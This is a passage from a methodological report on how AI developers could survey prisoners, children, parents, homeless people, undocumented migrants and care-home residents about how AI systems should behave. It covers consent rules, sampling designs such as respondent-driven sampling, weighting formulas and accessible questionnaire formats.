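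- the benefits of taking part are not so large, compared with ordinary prison life, that they impair a person's ability to weigh the risks
- the risks are ones that volunteers outside prison would accept
- the selection is fair, and neither staff nor other prisoners can interfere with it arbitrarily
- participants can understand the information they receive
- parole boards will ignore whether someone took part, and participants know this in advance

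The rules also limit the subject of the research. Low-risk studies may examine the causes and effects of imprisonment, prisons as institutions, or prisoners as incarcerated people. Other studies must address conditions that particularly affect prisoners or be likely to improve participants' health or well-being. A survey about AI in parole decisions fits these categories easily, but one about how a chatbot should discuss religion is harder to justify, even though it is no more dangerous.

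Low-risk surveys are often exempt from the usual requirements. Under a revision that took effect in 2018, a survey of a broader population can keep this exemption if it includes prisoners only incidentally. But a developer would have to recruit prisoners deliberately to get enough of them, so their inclusion wouldn't be incidental.

A company that pays for its own survey may fall outside these rules, although a prison or university partner will often insist on an ethics review anyway. The company would still be wise to follow the rules voluntarily, since most of them address real dangers. The limits on subject matter are the hardest to justify for opinion surveys. They protect prisoners from exploitation, but they also give researchers a reason to leave prisoners out of studies that include everyone else.

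### What prisoners could tell AI developers

People in prison already live with many kinds of AI. Penal Reform International describes a Chinese province that uses AI to predict prisoners' behaviour, a trial in Singapore of software that checks people's faces for distress during video visits, and an English application that flags possible isolation or self-harm. Several US state prison systems offer an AI therapy assistant on tablets at any hour. In an eight-month study, behavioural infractions fell by 28% among people who used it regularly, though regular users may have been more motivated to change.

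These systems raise questions that few people outside prison would think to ask. Should the therapy assistant tell staff when someone admits using drugs? Should it warn people at the start of each conversation that staff may read it? If software predicts that a person will be violent, should that person be able to see and challenge the prediction? A developer could test such questions with a few dozen prisoners, then put the best ones to a random sample.

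Prisoners should also get the general questions about honesty, politics and medical advice. They may answer these much like other people, but nobody can know this without asking. Most will eventually leave prison and use the same products as everyone else.

### Asking people who have left prison

Formerly incarcerated people are much easier to survey than current prisoners because they can join an online panel, try a chatbot and talk about prison without a guard nearby. The evidence is mixed on whether the two groups are similar enough for former prisoners to stand in for current ones.

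*Felony Status, Political Identity, and Civic Engagement* (2026) compares three national YouGov surveys taken after the 2022 midterm elections: one of adults with felony records who were not in prison, one of adults with similar demographics, and one of the general population. People with felony records voted much less often than the public and leaned slightly towards the Democrats, but demographics and the politics of where they lived largely explained both differences.

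In The Marshall Project's 2024 survey, by contrast, 23% of prisoners identified as Republicans and 18% as Democrats. A developer that surveyed people with felony records instead of prisoners might have got the direction of the party lean wrong. The comparison is imperfect because opinion may have shifted between 2022 and 2024, both samples consisted of volunteers, and many people with felony records have never been to prison. The substitute would have worked better in Washington state, where an analysis found that 59% of formerly incarcerated voters preferred the Republican Party. The Tacoma Daily Index describes that result as similar to the prison survey.

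Former prisoners can't stand in for everyone now in prison. Of the roughly 25,000 people who told The Marshall Project how long they would be in prison, more than half expected to stay for at least ten years or for the rest of their lives. People serving life without parole will almost never appear in a sample of former prisoners. People released ten years ago also can't describe using an AI therapist in a cell, because there were none then.

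Former prisoners are better as advisers on a prison survey than as substitutes for current prisoners. They can point out which questions would sound like a trap, which words would offend people and when a prison is quiet enough for an interview. They are also the right people to ask about AI systems that affect life after release, such as software that screens job applicants or monitors people on parole. Researchers should offer them the same privacy they offer prisoners they survey, because someone on parole may worry that a careless answer could send them back to prison.

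## Can children speak for themselves, and how well do parents speak for them?

About 2.4 billion people, roughly 30% of the world's population, are under 18, and the large AI value projects have recruited almost none of them.

A nine-year-old can answer questions about chatbots if the questions suit their age. As with prisoners, researchers usually have to go through a gatekeeper, in this case a parent or a school. Parents are poor substitutes for their children on many of the subjects that matter for AI, even though asking them is convenient when researchers already need their cooperation.

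### How many children use AI

The most popular chatbots require users to be at least 13, but many American children start earlier, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026). In a nationally representative survey of 1,211 people aged 9 to 17, 36% of 9-year-olds, 55% of 11-year-olds and 73% of 13-year-olds had used a chatbot. With about 135 children at each age, each figure has a margin of error of about 8 points, but the rise with age is much larger.

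The institute belongs to Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit that studies children's use of media. A few months earlier, the nonprofit's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) put chatbot use among 9- to 12-year-olds at 58%. The share of children who have ever used a chatbot can't have fallen much in half a year. The figures more likely differ because the autumn survey was about free time, as Common Sense Media (2026) explains on its page for the report, while the spring survey also covered school.

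Older teenagers use AI in many other countries too. Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed people aged 15 to 22 online in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 82% had used AI to look up information, 68% had asked it for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. Almost 40% of those in Brazil used AI daily, compared with 20% in the US, Canada and the UK. Gault puts the sample at more than 16,000, and the Russian news site *Vek* at 15,925. Most of the age range is 18 or over, so the results describe young adults at least as much as children.

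A developer can't tell what children want by measuring how much they use a product. In the autumn survey, only 15% of the 9- to 12-year-olds who had used AI said they enjoyed it "a lot". The Youth AI Safety Institute suggests that children may see AI as a tool, like a search engine, or may have mixed feelings about using it. Usage data would not distinguish between these explanations.

### What children can answer at different ages

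To answer a survey question, a person has to understand it, remember something relevant, form a judgement and fit that judgement to the available options. Children learn these skills gradually. The table roughly follows the stages used by the Dutch survey researchers Edith de Leeuw and Natacha Borgers, who have reviewed the evidence. Reading ability and concentration vary a good deal among children of the same age.

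| Age | What most children can do | Methods that suit them |
|---|---|---|
| Under 7 | Talk about things they have just seen or done | Play, drawings and short conversations |
| 7 to 10 | Answer short, literal questions about familiar things | An interviewer or recorded voice, pictures, few answer options |
| 11 to 15 | Complete a carefully tested questionnaire themselves | Screen or paper, in private, with plain wording |
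| 16 and 17 | Answer most adult questionnaires | The same methods as for adults |

Standard questionnaires become usable at about 7 or 8, with a lot of care, and fairly reliable at about 11. Younger children take words literally and struggle with negatives, so "A chatbot should not keep secrets" is a bad agree-or-disagree statement for them. They also tend to choose the ends of a rating scale. Three or four options, each labelled with a word or picture, work better than a scale from 0 to 10.

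Children also often answer questions that make no sense. In 1980 Martin Hughes and Robert Grieve asked 5- and 7-year-olds questions such as whether milk is bigger than water, and most of the children gave an answer. Later experiments by Waterman, Blades and Spencer found that children usually answered nonsensical yes-or-no questions but tended to admit that they didn't know the answer to nonsensical open questions. Adults at home and at school often ask children questions that the adults already know the answer to, so a child may treat an interview as a test and try to please the interviewer.

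Researchers can measure the tendency to agree by giving half of the children a statement and the other half its opposite. Suppose 68% agree that a chatbot should tell a parent when a child is being bullied, and 52% of the other half agree that it should keep this private. If every child had responded to the content, the two figures would add up to about 100%. The excess estimates how many children agree with anything:

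share who always agree = agreement with statement + agreement with its opposite − 100%

Here it is 20%. The remaining 80% consists of 48 points for telling a parent and 32 for privacy, so 60% of the children who responded to the content want the chatbot to tell. This assumes that no child rejects both statements. It is better to avoid the problem by presenting both options as equally acceptable: "Some children think the chatbot should tell a parent. Other children think it should keep the secret. What do you think?"

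Questions about values need especially careful wording because principles are abstract. Few 9-year-olds could say whether an AI system should respect a user's autonomy, but most could discuss a boy who asks a chatbot to do his homework. The interviewer can ask whether the chatbot should write the answers, give him hints or tell him to ask his teacher, then change one detail, such as the boy being ill or the work being due in ten minutes, to see whether the child's answer depends on it. Children could also compare two short chatbot replies read aloud, as adults can by telephone.

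Common Sense Media took several of these precautions in its spring survey. The children first saw a simple definition of AI with the names of familiar products, and half of them finished within about seven minutes. The research company SSRS had tested the questions in long interviews with six children aged 9 to 17. Six interviews are enough to catch the most confusing questions, but too few across that age range to show that a typical 9-year-old understands the questionnaire. The children also had to complete the survey online, which favours good readers.

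Children, like adults, also have misconceptions about AI. According to Common Sense Media, only 35% of the children correctly said that AI can't tell true things from false ones. A child who thinks AI can tell the difference may see no reason for a chatbot to admit uncertainty. Researchers could explain that AI can't, then check whether the child's answer changes.

### What children have said about AI

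The best surveys of teenagers ask what they expect from AI. The Pew Research Center surveyed 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 and their parents in autumn 2025. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports that 36% of the teenagers expected AI to have a positive effect on them personally over the next 20 years, and 15% a negative one. They were less hopeful about its effect on society, which 31% expected to be positive and 26% negative.

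The teenagers explained in their own words why they expected AI to have a positive or negative effect on society. Among those who expected a negative effect, 34% mentioned overreliance or a loss of critical thinking and creativity, and a quarter mentioned jobs. One girl wrote: "It destroys young people's minds and brains." Those who expected a positive effect most often said AI would make life better or easier.

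Younger children seem to have mixed feelings as well. In Common Sense Media's spring survey of 1,204 people aged 9 to 17, 52% expected AI to affect their lives about equally for better and worse in the next few years, 26% mostly for better and 14% mostly for worse.

These are predictions, so they give only indirect evidence of how children want AI to behave. Pew also asked whether AI would do certain jobs better or worse than people. About half of the teenagers thought it would be worse at making hiring decisions, and only 15% thought it would be better. About a third thought it would be better at teaching a skill, and a quarter thought it would be worse. Many might therefore welcome AI as a tutor but not want it to make hiring decisions. This is a guess, because someone can think that AI makes better decisions and still want a person to make them. About a quarter were unsure how AI would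 perform in hiring or medical diagnosis, so surveys should give teenagers a "not sure" option too.

Workshops come closer to asking children about values, but they reach far fewer of them. For a 2021 report, UNICEF (the United Nations children's agency) and its partners held workshops with about 250 adolescents in Brazil, Chile, South Africa, Sweden and the US. In Scotland, the charity Children's Parliament worked with the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for AI, to explore AI and children's rights with pupils at four primary schools. The children discussed subjects such as fairness, safety and how they should learn about AI.

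For a 2025 project on generative AI, the Turing Institute surveyed 780 children aged 8 to 12 in the UK and held workshops with about 40 children aged 9 to 11 in Scottish schools. Of the children surveyed, 22% had used generative AI. In the workshops, some children of colour were frustrated that image generators did not produce pictures of people who looked like them. Some children did not want to use the tools after learning about their environmental impact.

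The first of these findings is valuable even if only a few children experienced the fault, because a developer can check for it by generating more pictures. The second is harder to interpret because the organisers had told the children about AI's environmental harms. Children who had instead heard about its uses in medicine might have left more enthusiastic. A developer that wants to know how common the concern is could describe both harms and benefits to a larger sample, in random order.

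Consultations also go out of date. UNICEF published its report before ChatGPT existed, when most participants would have known AI from recommendations and voice assistants. Gallup's *The AI Paradox* (2026) describes declining optimism about AI among young Americans. A developer would need to repeat even a good survey every year or two, and recruit new children each time because the earlier participants will have grown older.

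### How well parents know what their children do

Parents are the obvious proxy respondents for children, meaning people who answer on their behalf. An easy test of how well they can do this is whether they know if their child uses a chatbot. In *What parents say about their teen’s AI use* (2026), McClain, Anderson and colleagues report that 51% of parents in Pew's survey said their teenager used chatbots, 18% said their teenager did not, and about three in ten weren't sure. Among the teenagers, 64% said they used chatbots.

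The error in the parents' figure depends on how a developer treats unsure answers. If the developer counts them as "no", the figure is 13 points too low. If the developer drops them, 51 of the remaining 69 points are "yes", which gives 74% and is 10 points too high. The error comes mainly from parents who don't know, so any estimate from proxies should report how many proxies couldn't answer.

Parents of younger children may miss even more. PSB Insights' *Pew Research Center*, a summary of another Pew survey, reports that 8% of parents said their child aged 12 or under used chatbots. Ages 9 to 12 are four of the thirteen years in that range, so even if all the reported users were that old, only about 26% of 9- to 12-year-olds would be using chatbots. By the children's own account, nearly half were using them in autumn 2026. Pew asked its question earlier, so part of this gap is probably real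 growth in use.

Parents can't report what their children keep from them, either. In Common Sense Media's spring survey, 17% of children who used chatbots had seen something from an AI that they felt "wasn't OK" or wasn't meant for someone their age. Only 33% of these children told a trusted adult the last time it happened. A developer that relied on parents to find out which answers upset children would miss many of them.

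### Why parents struggle with inner states

Psychologists have compared parents' and children's reports for decades, mostly about mental health. In a 2015 meta-analysis of 341 studies, Andres De Los Reyes and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.28 between different people's reports on the same child, including those from parents, teachers and the children themselves. A correlation of 1 would mean that they ranked the children identically, and 0 would mean that their reports were unrelated.

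An example with yes-or-no answers shows how weak 0.28 is. If half of the children and half of the parents say yes, then:

share of pairs who agree = (1 + correlation) ÷ 2

If half of the children say yes to a question and half of the parents say yes on their child's behalf, a correlation of 0.28 means that 64% of parents give the same answer as their own child, compared with 50% if they guessed at random. The parents' overall percentage would still match the children's exactly. Matching percentages therefore don't prove that parents know their own child's opinion, so researchers have to compare each parent's answer with their child's.

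Agreement was slightly higher for visible problems such as aggression (0.30) than for inner ones such as anxiety (0.25). The difference is clearer in research on children's quality of life. In a 2001 review of 14 studies, Christine Eiser and Rebecca Morse found that parents and children agreed better on physical functioning than on emotional or social life. Agreement was also better when the child had a long-term illness, perhaps because these parents watch their child more closely and talk about symptoms more often.

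A parent can see whether a child climbs the stairs, but has to infer whether the child feels left out. The child may behave differently at school, so a parent and a teacher can disagree while both are right. When parents have little evidence, they may rely on their own feelings instead.

Random errors also reduce agreement. A child who is tired or doesn't understand a question may give another answer a week later. Statisticians describe this with the formula:

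observed correlation = underlying correlation × √(reliability of child's answers × reliability of parent's answers)

Reliability here means how consistently a person's answers distinguish one child from another, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the parent's and the child's answers both have a reliability of 0.7, an observed correlation of 0.28 between them corresponds to an underlying correlation of 0.4. That is higher, but still far too low for the parent's answers to replace the child's. Researchers should ask some children the same questions twice to check whether their answers are stable, since a parent can't predict an opinion that changes every week.

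Opinions about how a chatbot should behave are inner states, like sadness or worry, but parents have less evidence of them because sadness and worry affect sleep and appetite. Only a little over half of the parents in Pew's survey had ever talked to their teenager about chatbots. So parent-child agreement about AI values might be lower than 0.28, unless most people think alike on the subject.

### The same AI questions for parents and children

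Common Sense Media has asked parents and children similar questions about AI. It published results for American parents and children aged 12 to 17 in March 2026, and for families in Denmark, the Netherlands, Poland and Spain in May 2026.

| Question | Where | Young people | Parents |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will benefit society | US | Over half | Under half |
| Worried about AI's effect on creativity | US | 62% | 70% |
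| Worried about AI misusing children's data | US | 76% | 84% |
| Support government oversight of AI | US | About 75% | About 75% |
| AI will improve teenagers' learning | Four EU countries | 50% | 22% |
| Schools should teach responsible AI use | Four EU countries | 71% | 66% |
| Confident that AI companies prioritise teenagers' safety | Four EU countries | About 25% | 8% |

A developer that surveyed only parents would have got the right overall figure on government oversight but been wrong by 28 points on learning. In the US, most young people also thought using AI in school assignments was innovative and should be encouraged, while most parents thought it was unacceptable and should have consequences. The announcements give no sample sizes, so the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance.

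The European parents also tended to overestimate how often teenagers use AI for companionship and underestimate how often they use it to search for information. News reports about AI companions may have shaped the parents' impressions more than what they saw at home.

These parents were giving their own opinions, however, and some might have predicted their child's answer correctly if asked to. Parents have good reasons for wanting limits. In Pew's survey, only 18% of parents were comfortable with their teenager getting emotional support from a chatbot, although 12% of teenagers had already done so. A developer should learn both the parents' objections and the teenagers' reasons, and record them separately.

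A developer could test parents as proxies by asking a few hundred of them to predict their child's answers before the child responds. It could then put more trust in parents' predictions on any questions where they did well. It should not extend the result to children too young to take part, because a parent who predicts a 12-year-old's opinion correctly may be drawing on years of conversation that a 5-year-old hasn't had. Proxies for adults raise similar problems, but a relative can often remember opinions the adult once expressed.

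### Consent, assent and privacy

Before they survey a child, researchers usually need consent, which is legally valid permission, from a parent or guardian. They also usually need the child's assent, meaning that the child understands roughly what will happen and agrees to it. Under the US federal rules for research with children, merely failing to object does not count as assent. Surveys of children also don't qualify for an exemption that most low-risk surveys of adults receive.

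Children's assent should be more than a formality. The Digital Wellness Lab's *How Teens Are Using AI to Learn, Create, and Connect* (2026) reports a survey of nearly 3,000 people aged 13 to 17 in Brazil, France and the US. The teenagers agreed to take part by clicking "next" under a statement that they could withdraw at any time. A click is easy to record but doesn't show whether a child read the statement. An interviewer could ask younger children to explain in their own words who will see their answers and how they can stop.

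Data protection law makes it harder to recruit children directly online. In the US, a website aimed at children must get a parent's verifiable consent before it collects personal information from anyone under 13. In the EU, online services that rely on consent to process a child's data need a parent's permission if the child is under 16, though member states can lower that age to 13. A chatbot company therefore can't simply show a survey to users who seem young. It might also have to collect more data to work out who they are, which would conflict with the aim of protecting their privacy.

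Most good American surveys therefore start with a panel of adults. SSRS, for example, emailed parents on its panel, who could consent or decline on their child's behalf. Parents with several eligible children at home had to choose the one with the most recent birthday. This rule, if followed, stops parents from choosing the most talkative child. NORC's *Spotlight on Health* describes another teenage panel recruited through adult members, again with a parent's consent.

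When parents must consent, their views can affect which children are surveyed. Suppose half of parents allow chatbots and half restrict them, and 80% of children in the first group use them, compared with 40% in the second. If 60% of the permissive parents consent but only 30% of the restrictive ones do, two-thirds of the participants will come from permissive homes. About 67% of the children surveyed will then use chatbots, compared with 60% of all children. Researchers can reduce this bias by asking parents a few questions before requesting consent, to learn how families who refuse differ from those who agree.

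Surveys that recruit through parents can also miss children who don't live with one. Pew's results cover only teenagers living with their parents, which leaves out many in foster care or youth detention. These teenagers' experience of AI might be unusual, for example if a child welfare agency uses it to assess risk.

A parent who has consented can still influence the answers by sitting next to the child. SSRS let families finish the survey later if the child wasn't available, and researchers could use the same option to let a child wait for a private moment. They should tell parents in advance that parents won't see the answers. As in prisons, researchers may be unable to promise complete secrecy, and they need to tell the child before the questions start that they might have to act on a report of abuse.

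### Sampling through schools

Researchers can recruit children through schools instead of through adult survey panels. They can draw a random sample of schools, then of classes or pupils within them, much as statisticians sample prisons and then prisoners. This can include children whose parents have no internet access or would never join a panel. Pupils can answer on school computers, or on paper if there are none.

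The choice of schools matters a great deal. In the Turing Institute's survey, 52% of children at private schools had used generative AI, compared with 18% at state schools. A developer that recruits the first schools to reply to its email might get mostly schools with spare staff and an interest in technology, so head teachers' refusals would bias the sample before any child was surveyed.

If a school survey requires parents to sign a consent form, many children are left out because the form is forgotten in a child's bag. If children are included unless a parent objects, far more take part, but some parents may not have known about the survey. US law gives parents additional rights when schools survey pupils about sensitive subjects such as politics, religion and sexual behaviour. These are among the subjects where people most often disagree about what a chatbot should say, so a developer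 that wants children's views on them should allow plenty of time for consent.

Pupils may treat a classroom questionnaire as a test, or copy a friend's answers. Teenagers may give silly answers if their classmates can see the screen. An outside researcher should explain that there are no right answers, and the teacher should stay where they can't see the screens.

The biggest weakness of school samples is that they leave out children who aren't in school. UNESCO, the United Nations education agency, estimates that about 270 million school-age children and young people are out of school worldwide. They make up about 36% of the age group in low-income countries, compared with 3% in high-income countries. If their opinions differed from pupils' by 20 percentage points, a school survey would be off by about 7 points in low-income countries and less than 1 point in high-income countries.

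Children out of school may be working, caring for relatives or living with a disability that the local school doesn't accommodate. They may have the most to gain from an AI tutor that speaks their language, but may also have no teacher to notice its mistakes. Few of them are likely to be in an online panel, so adding an online sample to a school sample would probably still miss most of them. Household interviewers could reach many of them. UNICEF already supports household surveys in many poorer countries, and a developer could pay to add questions for one randomly chosen child in each home.

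## How can homeless people, undocumented migrants, care-home residents and people afraid to answer be surveyed?

Household surveys can reach many children who are out of school, but they miss people who have no home or live in institutions. Other people have an address but can't read the questionnaire, don't speak its language or fear the consequences of answering honestly. Survey researchers have methods for each of these problems, mostly from public health and political science, but the large AI value projects have used almost none of them.

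Some of these groups are small. On a given night in 2023, more than 650,000 people in the US were homeless, according to Fields, Assaf and colleagues (2025) in *Health Care Access and Use Among Adults Experiencing Homelessness*. That is about 0.2% of the population, too few to change a national result much. But a developer may still need homeless people's views on systems that affect them, such as software that ranks people for housing.

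### Sampling the places where people go

Homeless people are not on any list that researchers can sample from, so researchers can use time-location sampling instead. They list the places where homeless people spend time, randomly select places and times to visit, and then randomly select people to interview there.

A study of homelessness in California used much the same method. The University of California, San Francisco (UCSF, 2023) divided the state into eight regions and chose one county in each. Its researchers then listed encampments, shelters, free meals, showers and community centres, and drew a random sample of these places. Fields and colleagues report that 79% of the 3,865 people the team approached took part in interviews of 45 to 60 minutes, for a gift card worth $30 or $35. By comparison, only about 21% of adults at the sampled addresses answered the UK government's postal survey.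 Finding homeless people may therefore be much harder than persuading them to take part.

The California results needed heavy weighting. About 64% of participants had mostly slept outdoors, in vehicles or in similar places, but the weighted figure is 78%. The weights relied partly on an official one-night count of homeless people, so any error in that count affects the results.

People who visit a place often are more likely to be there when an interviewer comes. Someone who eats at a soup kitchen every day is seven times as likely to be present on a random day as someone who eats there once a week. Interviewers can ask people how often they come, and researchers can count the daily visitor one-seventh as much as the weekly visitor.

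Weighting can't make up for people a survey never reaches. *The Where and How for Reaching Transgender Women* compared two simultaneous surveys of transgender women and men who have sex with men in Guatemala City. One sampled people at venues, and the other recruited them through their acquaintances. In the second survey, 21% of participants did not go to such venues. Only 11% of this group had a university education, compared with 27% of the people sampled at venues.

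### Recruiting through acquaintances

The second Guatemalan survey used respondent-driven sampling, which Heckathorn (1997) introduced in *Respondent-Driven Sampling* for "hidden" populations. These populations, such as undocumented migrants, have no sampling frame, and their members may be in danger if others learn that they belong. For a 2012 report, the criminologist Sheldon Zhang and colleagues used the method to interview more than 800 unauthorised migrant workers in San Diego County about trafficking and abuse at work.

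Gile, Beaudry and colleagues (2018) describe the usual procedure in *Methods for Inference from Respondent-Driven Sampling Data*:

1. Researchers choose two to ten people they can already reach, called seeds, who should differ from each other as much as possible.
2. They interview each seed and hand over about three numbered coupons.
3. The seeds give the coupons to acquaintances in the same population, who bring them to an interview site.
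4. The new participants answer the questions, say how many people they know in the population, and get coupons of their own.

Participants receive a payment for the interview and usually another for each acquaintance they recruit. They never have to name anyone, which is important when a name could lead to deportation. Limiting how many recruitment coupons each person can hand out stops one popular person from filling the sample with friends, and lets recruitment spread beyond the first participants' social circles.

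A person with many acquaintances is more likely to receive a coupon. In *Probability Based Estimation Theory for Respondent Driven Sampling* (2008), Volz and Heckathorn correct for this by weighting each person by one over their number of contacts:

estimated share = sum of (1 ÷ contacts) for people who agree ÷ sum of (1 ÷ contacts) for everyone

Suppose five migrants say whether a chatbot should remember what users told it in earlier conversations:

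| Respondent | Contacts | Weight | Agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 0.05 | Yes |
| B | 10 | 0.10 | Yes |
| C | 10 | 0.10 | No |
| D | 5 | 0.20 | No |
| E | 2 | 0.50 | No |

Two of the five agree, so the raw figure is 40%. Their weights add up to 0.15 and all five add up to 0.95, so the weighted figure is 0.15 ÷ 0.95, or about 16%.

E has more than half of the total weight. If E knew four people but forgot two, the correct result would be 21%. A mistake by A matters much less, since changing A's contacts from 20 to 30 only lowers the result to 14%. This is fortunate, because *A review of reported network degree and recruitment characteristics* (Avery, Macpherson and colleagues, 2021) found that people with more than 15 contacts report the number imprecisely. In a real sample of several hundred, no single person has this much influence, but interviewers should still take care when someone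 reports only a few contacts.

King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, has used the method since 2022 to survey people who sleep outdoors or in vehicles. Almquist, Kahveci and colleagues (2024), in *Innovating a community-driven enumeration and needs assessment of people experiencing homelessness*, report 671 interviews in 24 days in 2022 and about 1,450 in 11 days in 2024. More interview sites, more volunteers and better software accounted for much of the increase. The January 2026 survey collected more than 2,000 responses, according to the UW eScience Institute's *A new approach to understanding homelessness in King County* (2026).

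The survey also helps the county estimate how many people are homeless, which a developer would need to know to give them the right weight in a national result. Shelters already know how many people they house, so the survey has to supply only the share of homeless people who sleep elsewhere:

unsheltered people = sheltered people × unsheltered share ÷ (1 − unsheltered share)

*Counting Those Living Unsheltered* (McShane, 2026) gives 2026 totals of 6,536 sheltered and 11,829 unsheltered people, so 64% were unsheltered.

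### How far off the estimates can be

People tend to recruit others like themselves, so each new participant adds less information than a random one would. Statisticians measure this loss with the design effect. Dividing the sample size by the design effect gives the size of an equally precise random sample.

In *Assessing respondent-driven sampling*, Goel and Salganik (2010) tested the method on 85 real social networks in which researchers already knew everyone's characteristics. One connected 4,430 people in Colorado Springs, many of them drug injectors or sex workers, and the others were friendship networks in American schools. They simulated 10,000 surveys of 500 people on each network, assuming that every participant followed the rules perfectly.

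The estimates were right on average but varied widely from one simulated survey to the next. The median design effect was 11.0 in Colorado Springs and 5.9 in the schools, while all 91 studies in an earlier review assumed less than 2.5. With a design effect of 11, a survey of 500 people is only as precise as a random sample of 45, and its margin of error is about 15 percentage points instead of 4. The usual formulas understated this variation, so their 95% confidence intervals typically contained the true figure only 52% of the time in Colorado Springs and 62% in the schools.

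Spiller, Gile and colleagues (2018) reached a more favourable result in *Evaluating variance estimators for respondent-driven sampling*. They built artificial networks from 40 surveys of American drug injectors and found design effects of 1 to 3, with intervals that contained the true value 93% of the time on average. The results may differ partly because Goel and Salganik let a simulated survey recruit the same person more than once, which real surveys try to prevent. Spiller and colleagues found that results are sensitive to this choice. But artificial networks may lack the tight cliques of real ones, a fault that Goel and Salganik had found in earlier simulations.

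Both sets of results depend on participants recruiting others roughly as the theory assumes, which they often don't. Rudolph, Nance and colleagues (2024) checked seven surveys of rural Americans who use drugs in *Evaluation of respondent-driven sampling in seven studies of people who use drugs*. Of the 562 seeds, the participants researchers chose to start recruitment, 45% recruited nobody and only 8% started a chain of five or more rounds. Short chains leave the sample dependent on the choice of seeds. Weighting changed the results only slightly, but that doesn't show that either the weighted or the unweighted results were accurate.

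Statisticians have since developed better ways to calculate the uncertainty. *General Regression Methods for Respondent-Driven Sampling Data* (2020) describes one method that tends to overstate the uncertainty, which is safer than understating it, and a newer one that did better in tests. A developer planning such a survey could assume a design effect of 4. A sample of 1,000 would then have a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, which is precise enough to tell whether a large majority supports a principle.

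Even a large sample will miss people without acquaintances in the group, such as a migrant working as a live-in cleaner. The coupon numbers also show who knows whom, which could be dangerous if immigration authorities obtained them. In King County, interviewers recorded only the first two letters of each name and the month and year of birth, and kept contact details separate from the answers. A survey of undocumented migrants should collect even less, and could pay in cash so that nobody has to give a telephone number.

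### Care homes, hospitals and hostels

People in care homes are easy to find, but most household surveys leave them out. The 2020 US census counted about 8.2 million people, or 2.5% of the population, in "group quarters", which include nursing homes, shelters, prisons and student housing.

Researchers can select care homes from an official register and then select residents within each home, as statisticians do with prisons and prisoners. England's Adult Social Care Survey instead samples from councils' records of people whose care the councils fund or arrange, some of whom live in care homes. This produces a good sample of those people but misses most residents who arrange and pay for their own care.

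Timing matters when people stay somewhere only briefly. For South Korea's first national survey of homeless people, in 2016, researchers worked through 138 institutions, including shelters and rehabilitation and healthcare facilities. According to *Differences in Utilization of Medical and Dental Services among Homeless People*, they held the initial count shortly before people received their benefits, because many moved to motels afterwards. Hospital patients may leave within days, so England's survey of inpatients contacts people after they have gone home. They can then criticise a hospital when they no longer depend on its staff.

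Care-home managers can refuse access for good reasons, such as a flu outbreak. The bigger risk is that they grant access but choose who takes part, as prison staff might. Researchers should draw the names themselves and record the reason for each resident staff exclude. If a manager excludes 25 of a home's 40 residents as too confused, the survey loses more than 60% of them before interviews begin.

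The presence of staff can also influence residents' answers. A resident who needs a carer's help with washing may not want to say in front of that carer that an AI system should report neglect. As in prisons, staff should stay out of earshot, but they can wait nearby in case the resident becomes distressed.

### People with dementia or an intellectual disability

The Alzheimer's Society, a British charity, estimates that about 70% of care-home residents in the UK have dementia or severe memory problems, so a survey that excludes them covers only a minority of residents. In a 2001 study, Lynn Friss Feinberg and Carol Whitlatch found that people with mild to moderate cognitive impairment could give consistent answers about their preferences for everyday care. Someone who forgets recent events can still know whether they want a machine to wake them.

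A diagnosis is a poor reason to exclude someone. English law presumes that adults can make a decision unless there is evidence that they can't, and requires others to give them practical help before concluding that they can't. Interviewers can check understanding by asking the person to explain the survey in their own words. The California researchers used this "teach-back" method with homeless people, and it suits care homes equally well.

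The next step is to make the questions easier. An easy-read questionnaire uses short sentences that each contain one idea and have a picture beside them. The Adult Social Care Survey has an easy-read version for people with learning disabilities. Talking Mats, a tool from Scotland, lets people answer by placing picture cards under symbols for "yes", "unsure" and "no". Joan Murphy and colleagues found that people with dementia communicated better with the mats than in ordinary conversation. A card could show a chatbot reminding someone to take a pill, or telling a daughter that her father has missed one.

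Yes-or-no questions are risky for people with intellectual disabilities. In 1981, Carol Sigelman and colleagues found that they often said yes to both of two opposite questions. As with young children, a choice between two options works better, especially with pictures. The interviewer can later repeat the question with the options in reverse order. Someone who answers at random will match their earlier answer half the time, so their chance of matching on all five of five questions is 1 in 32, or about 3%. Someone who matches on all five very probably has real preferences.

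Some people need someone to help them answer. A helper can repeat a question, hold up a card or interpret a gesture, but should not suggest an answer. The interviewer should record who helped and how, so that researchers can check whether people helped by a relative answered differently from those helped by someone independent. If the helper has to guess what the person would say, researchers should classify the answer separately as a proxy answer.

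### Small languages and people who can't read

Translating a questionnaire takes more than one translator. The traditional check is back-translation, in which a second translator puts the translation back into the original language without seeing the original. This catches lost words and reversed meanings, but a bad translation can still pass, because a word-for-word version that sounds strange to ordinary speakers is easy to translate back. The European Social Survey instead has two people translate independently, then meet a reviewer to settle the differences. The team tests the result on a small group before the main survey.

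Value terms are the hardest to translate. The linguist Anna Wierzbicka has argued that many languages have no exact equivalent of the English word "fair". A translator may choose a word closer to "just", "equal" or "honest", and people in two countries will then vote on different principles that the survey treats as the same. A developer could instead ask about a case, such as a chatbot that gives a landlord more help than a tenant. It could also ask a few speakers of each language to explain a term in their own words and give an example.

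Even well-translated surveys can produce misleading comparisons, because people use rating scales differently. In a 2004 study, Gary King and colleagues asked people in China and Mexico how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them. The Chinese respondents rated their influence higher, although Mexico had competitive elections and China did not. The researchers had also asked everyone to rate the same imaginary people, and when they used those ratings to correct for differences in how people used the scale, the order of the two countries reversed. A developer could do the same by asking people in every country to rate the politeness of the same chatbot reply before asking them how polite a chatbot should be.

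For people who can't read, a device can play each question through headphones while they touch a picture or colour to answer. UNESCO estimates that about 740 million people aged 15 or over lack basic literacy. Headphones also keep the questions private. In a 1998 experiment with American boys aged 15 to 19, Charles Turner and colleagues found that 5.5% of those using headphones and a computer reported sex with another male, compared with 1.5% of those answering on paper.

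The psychologist Shalom Schwartz developed a questionnaire about values that works well when read aloud. It describes a person in a sentence or two, such as someone who thinks loyalty to friends is important, and asks how similar the respondent is to that person. Schwartz designed it partly for people with little schooling, who found it hard to rate abstract values from a list. Questions about AI could follow the same pattern: "This person wants a machine to tell her the truth, even when it hurts. How much is she like you?"

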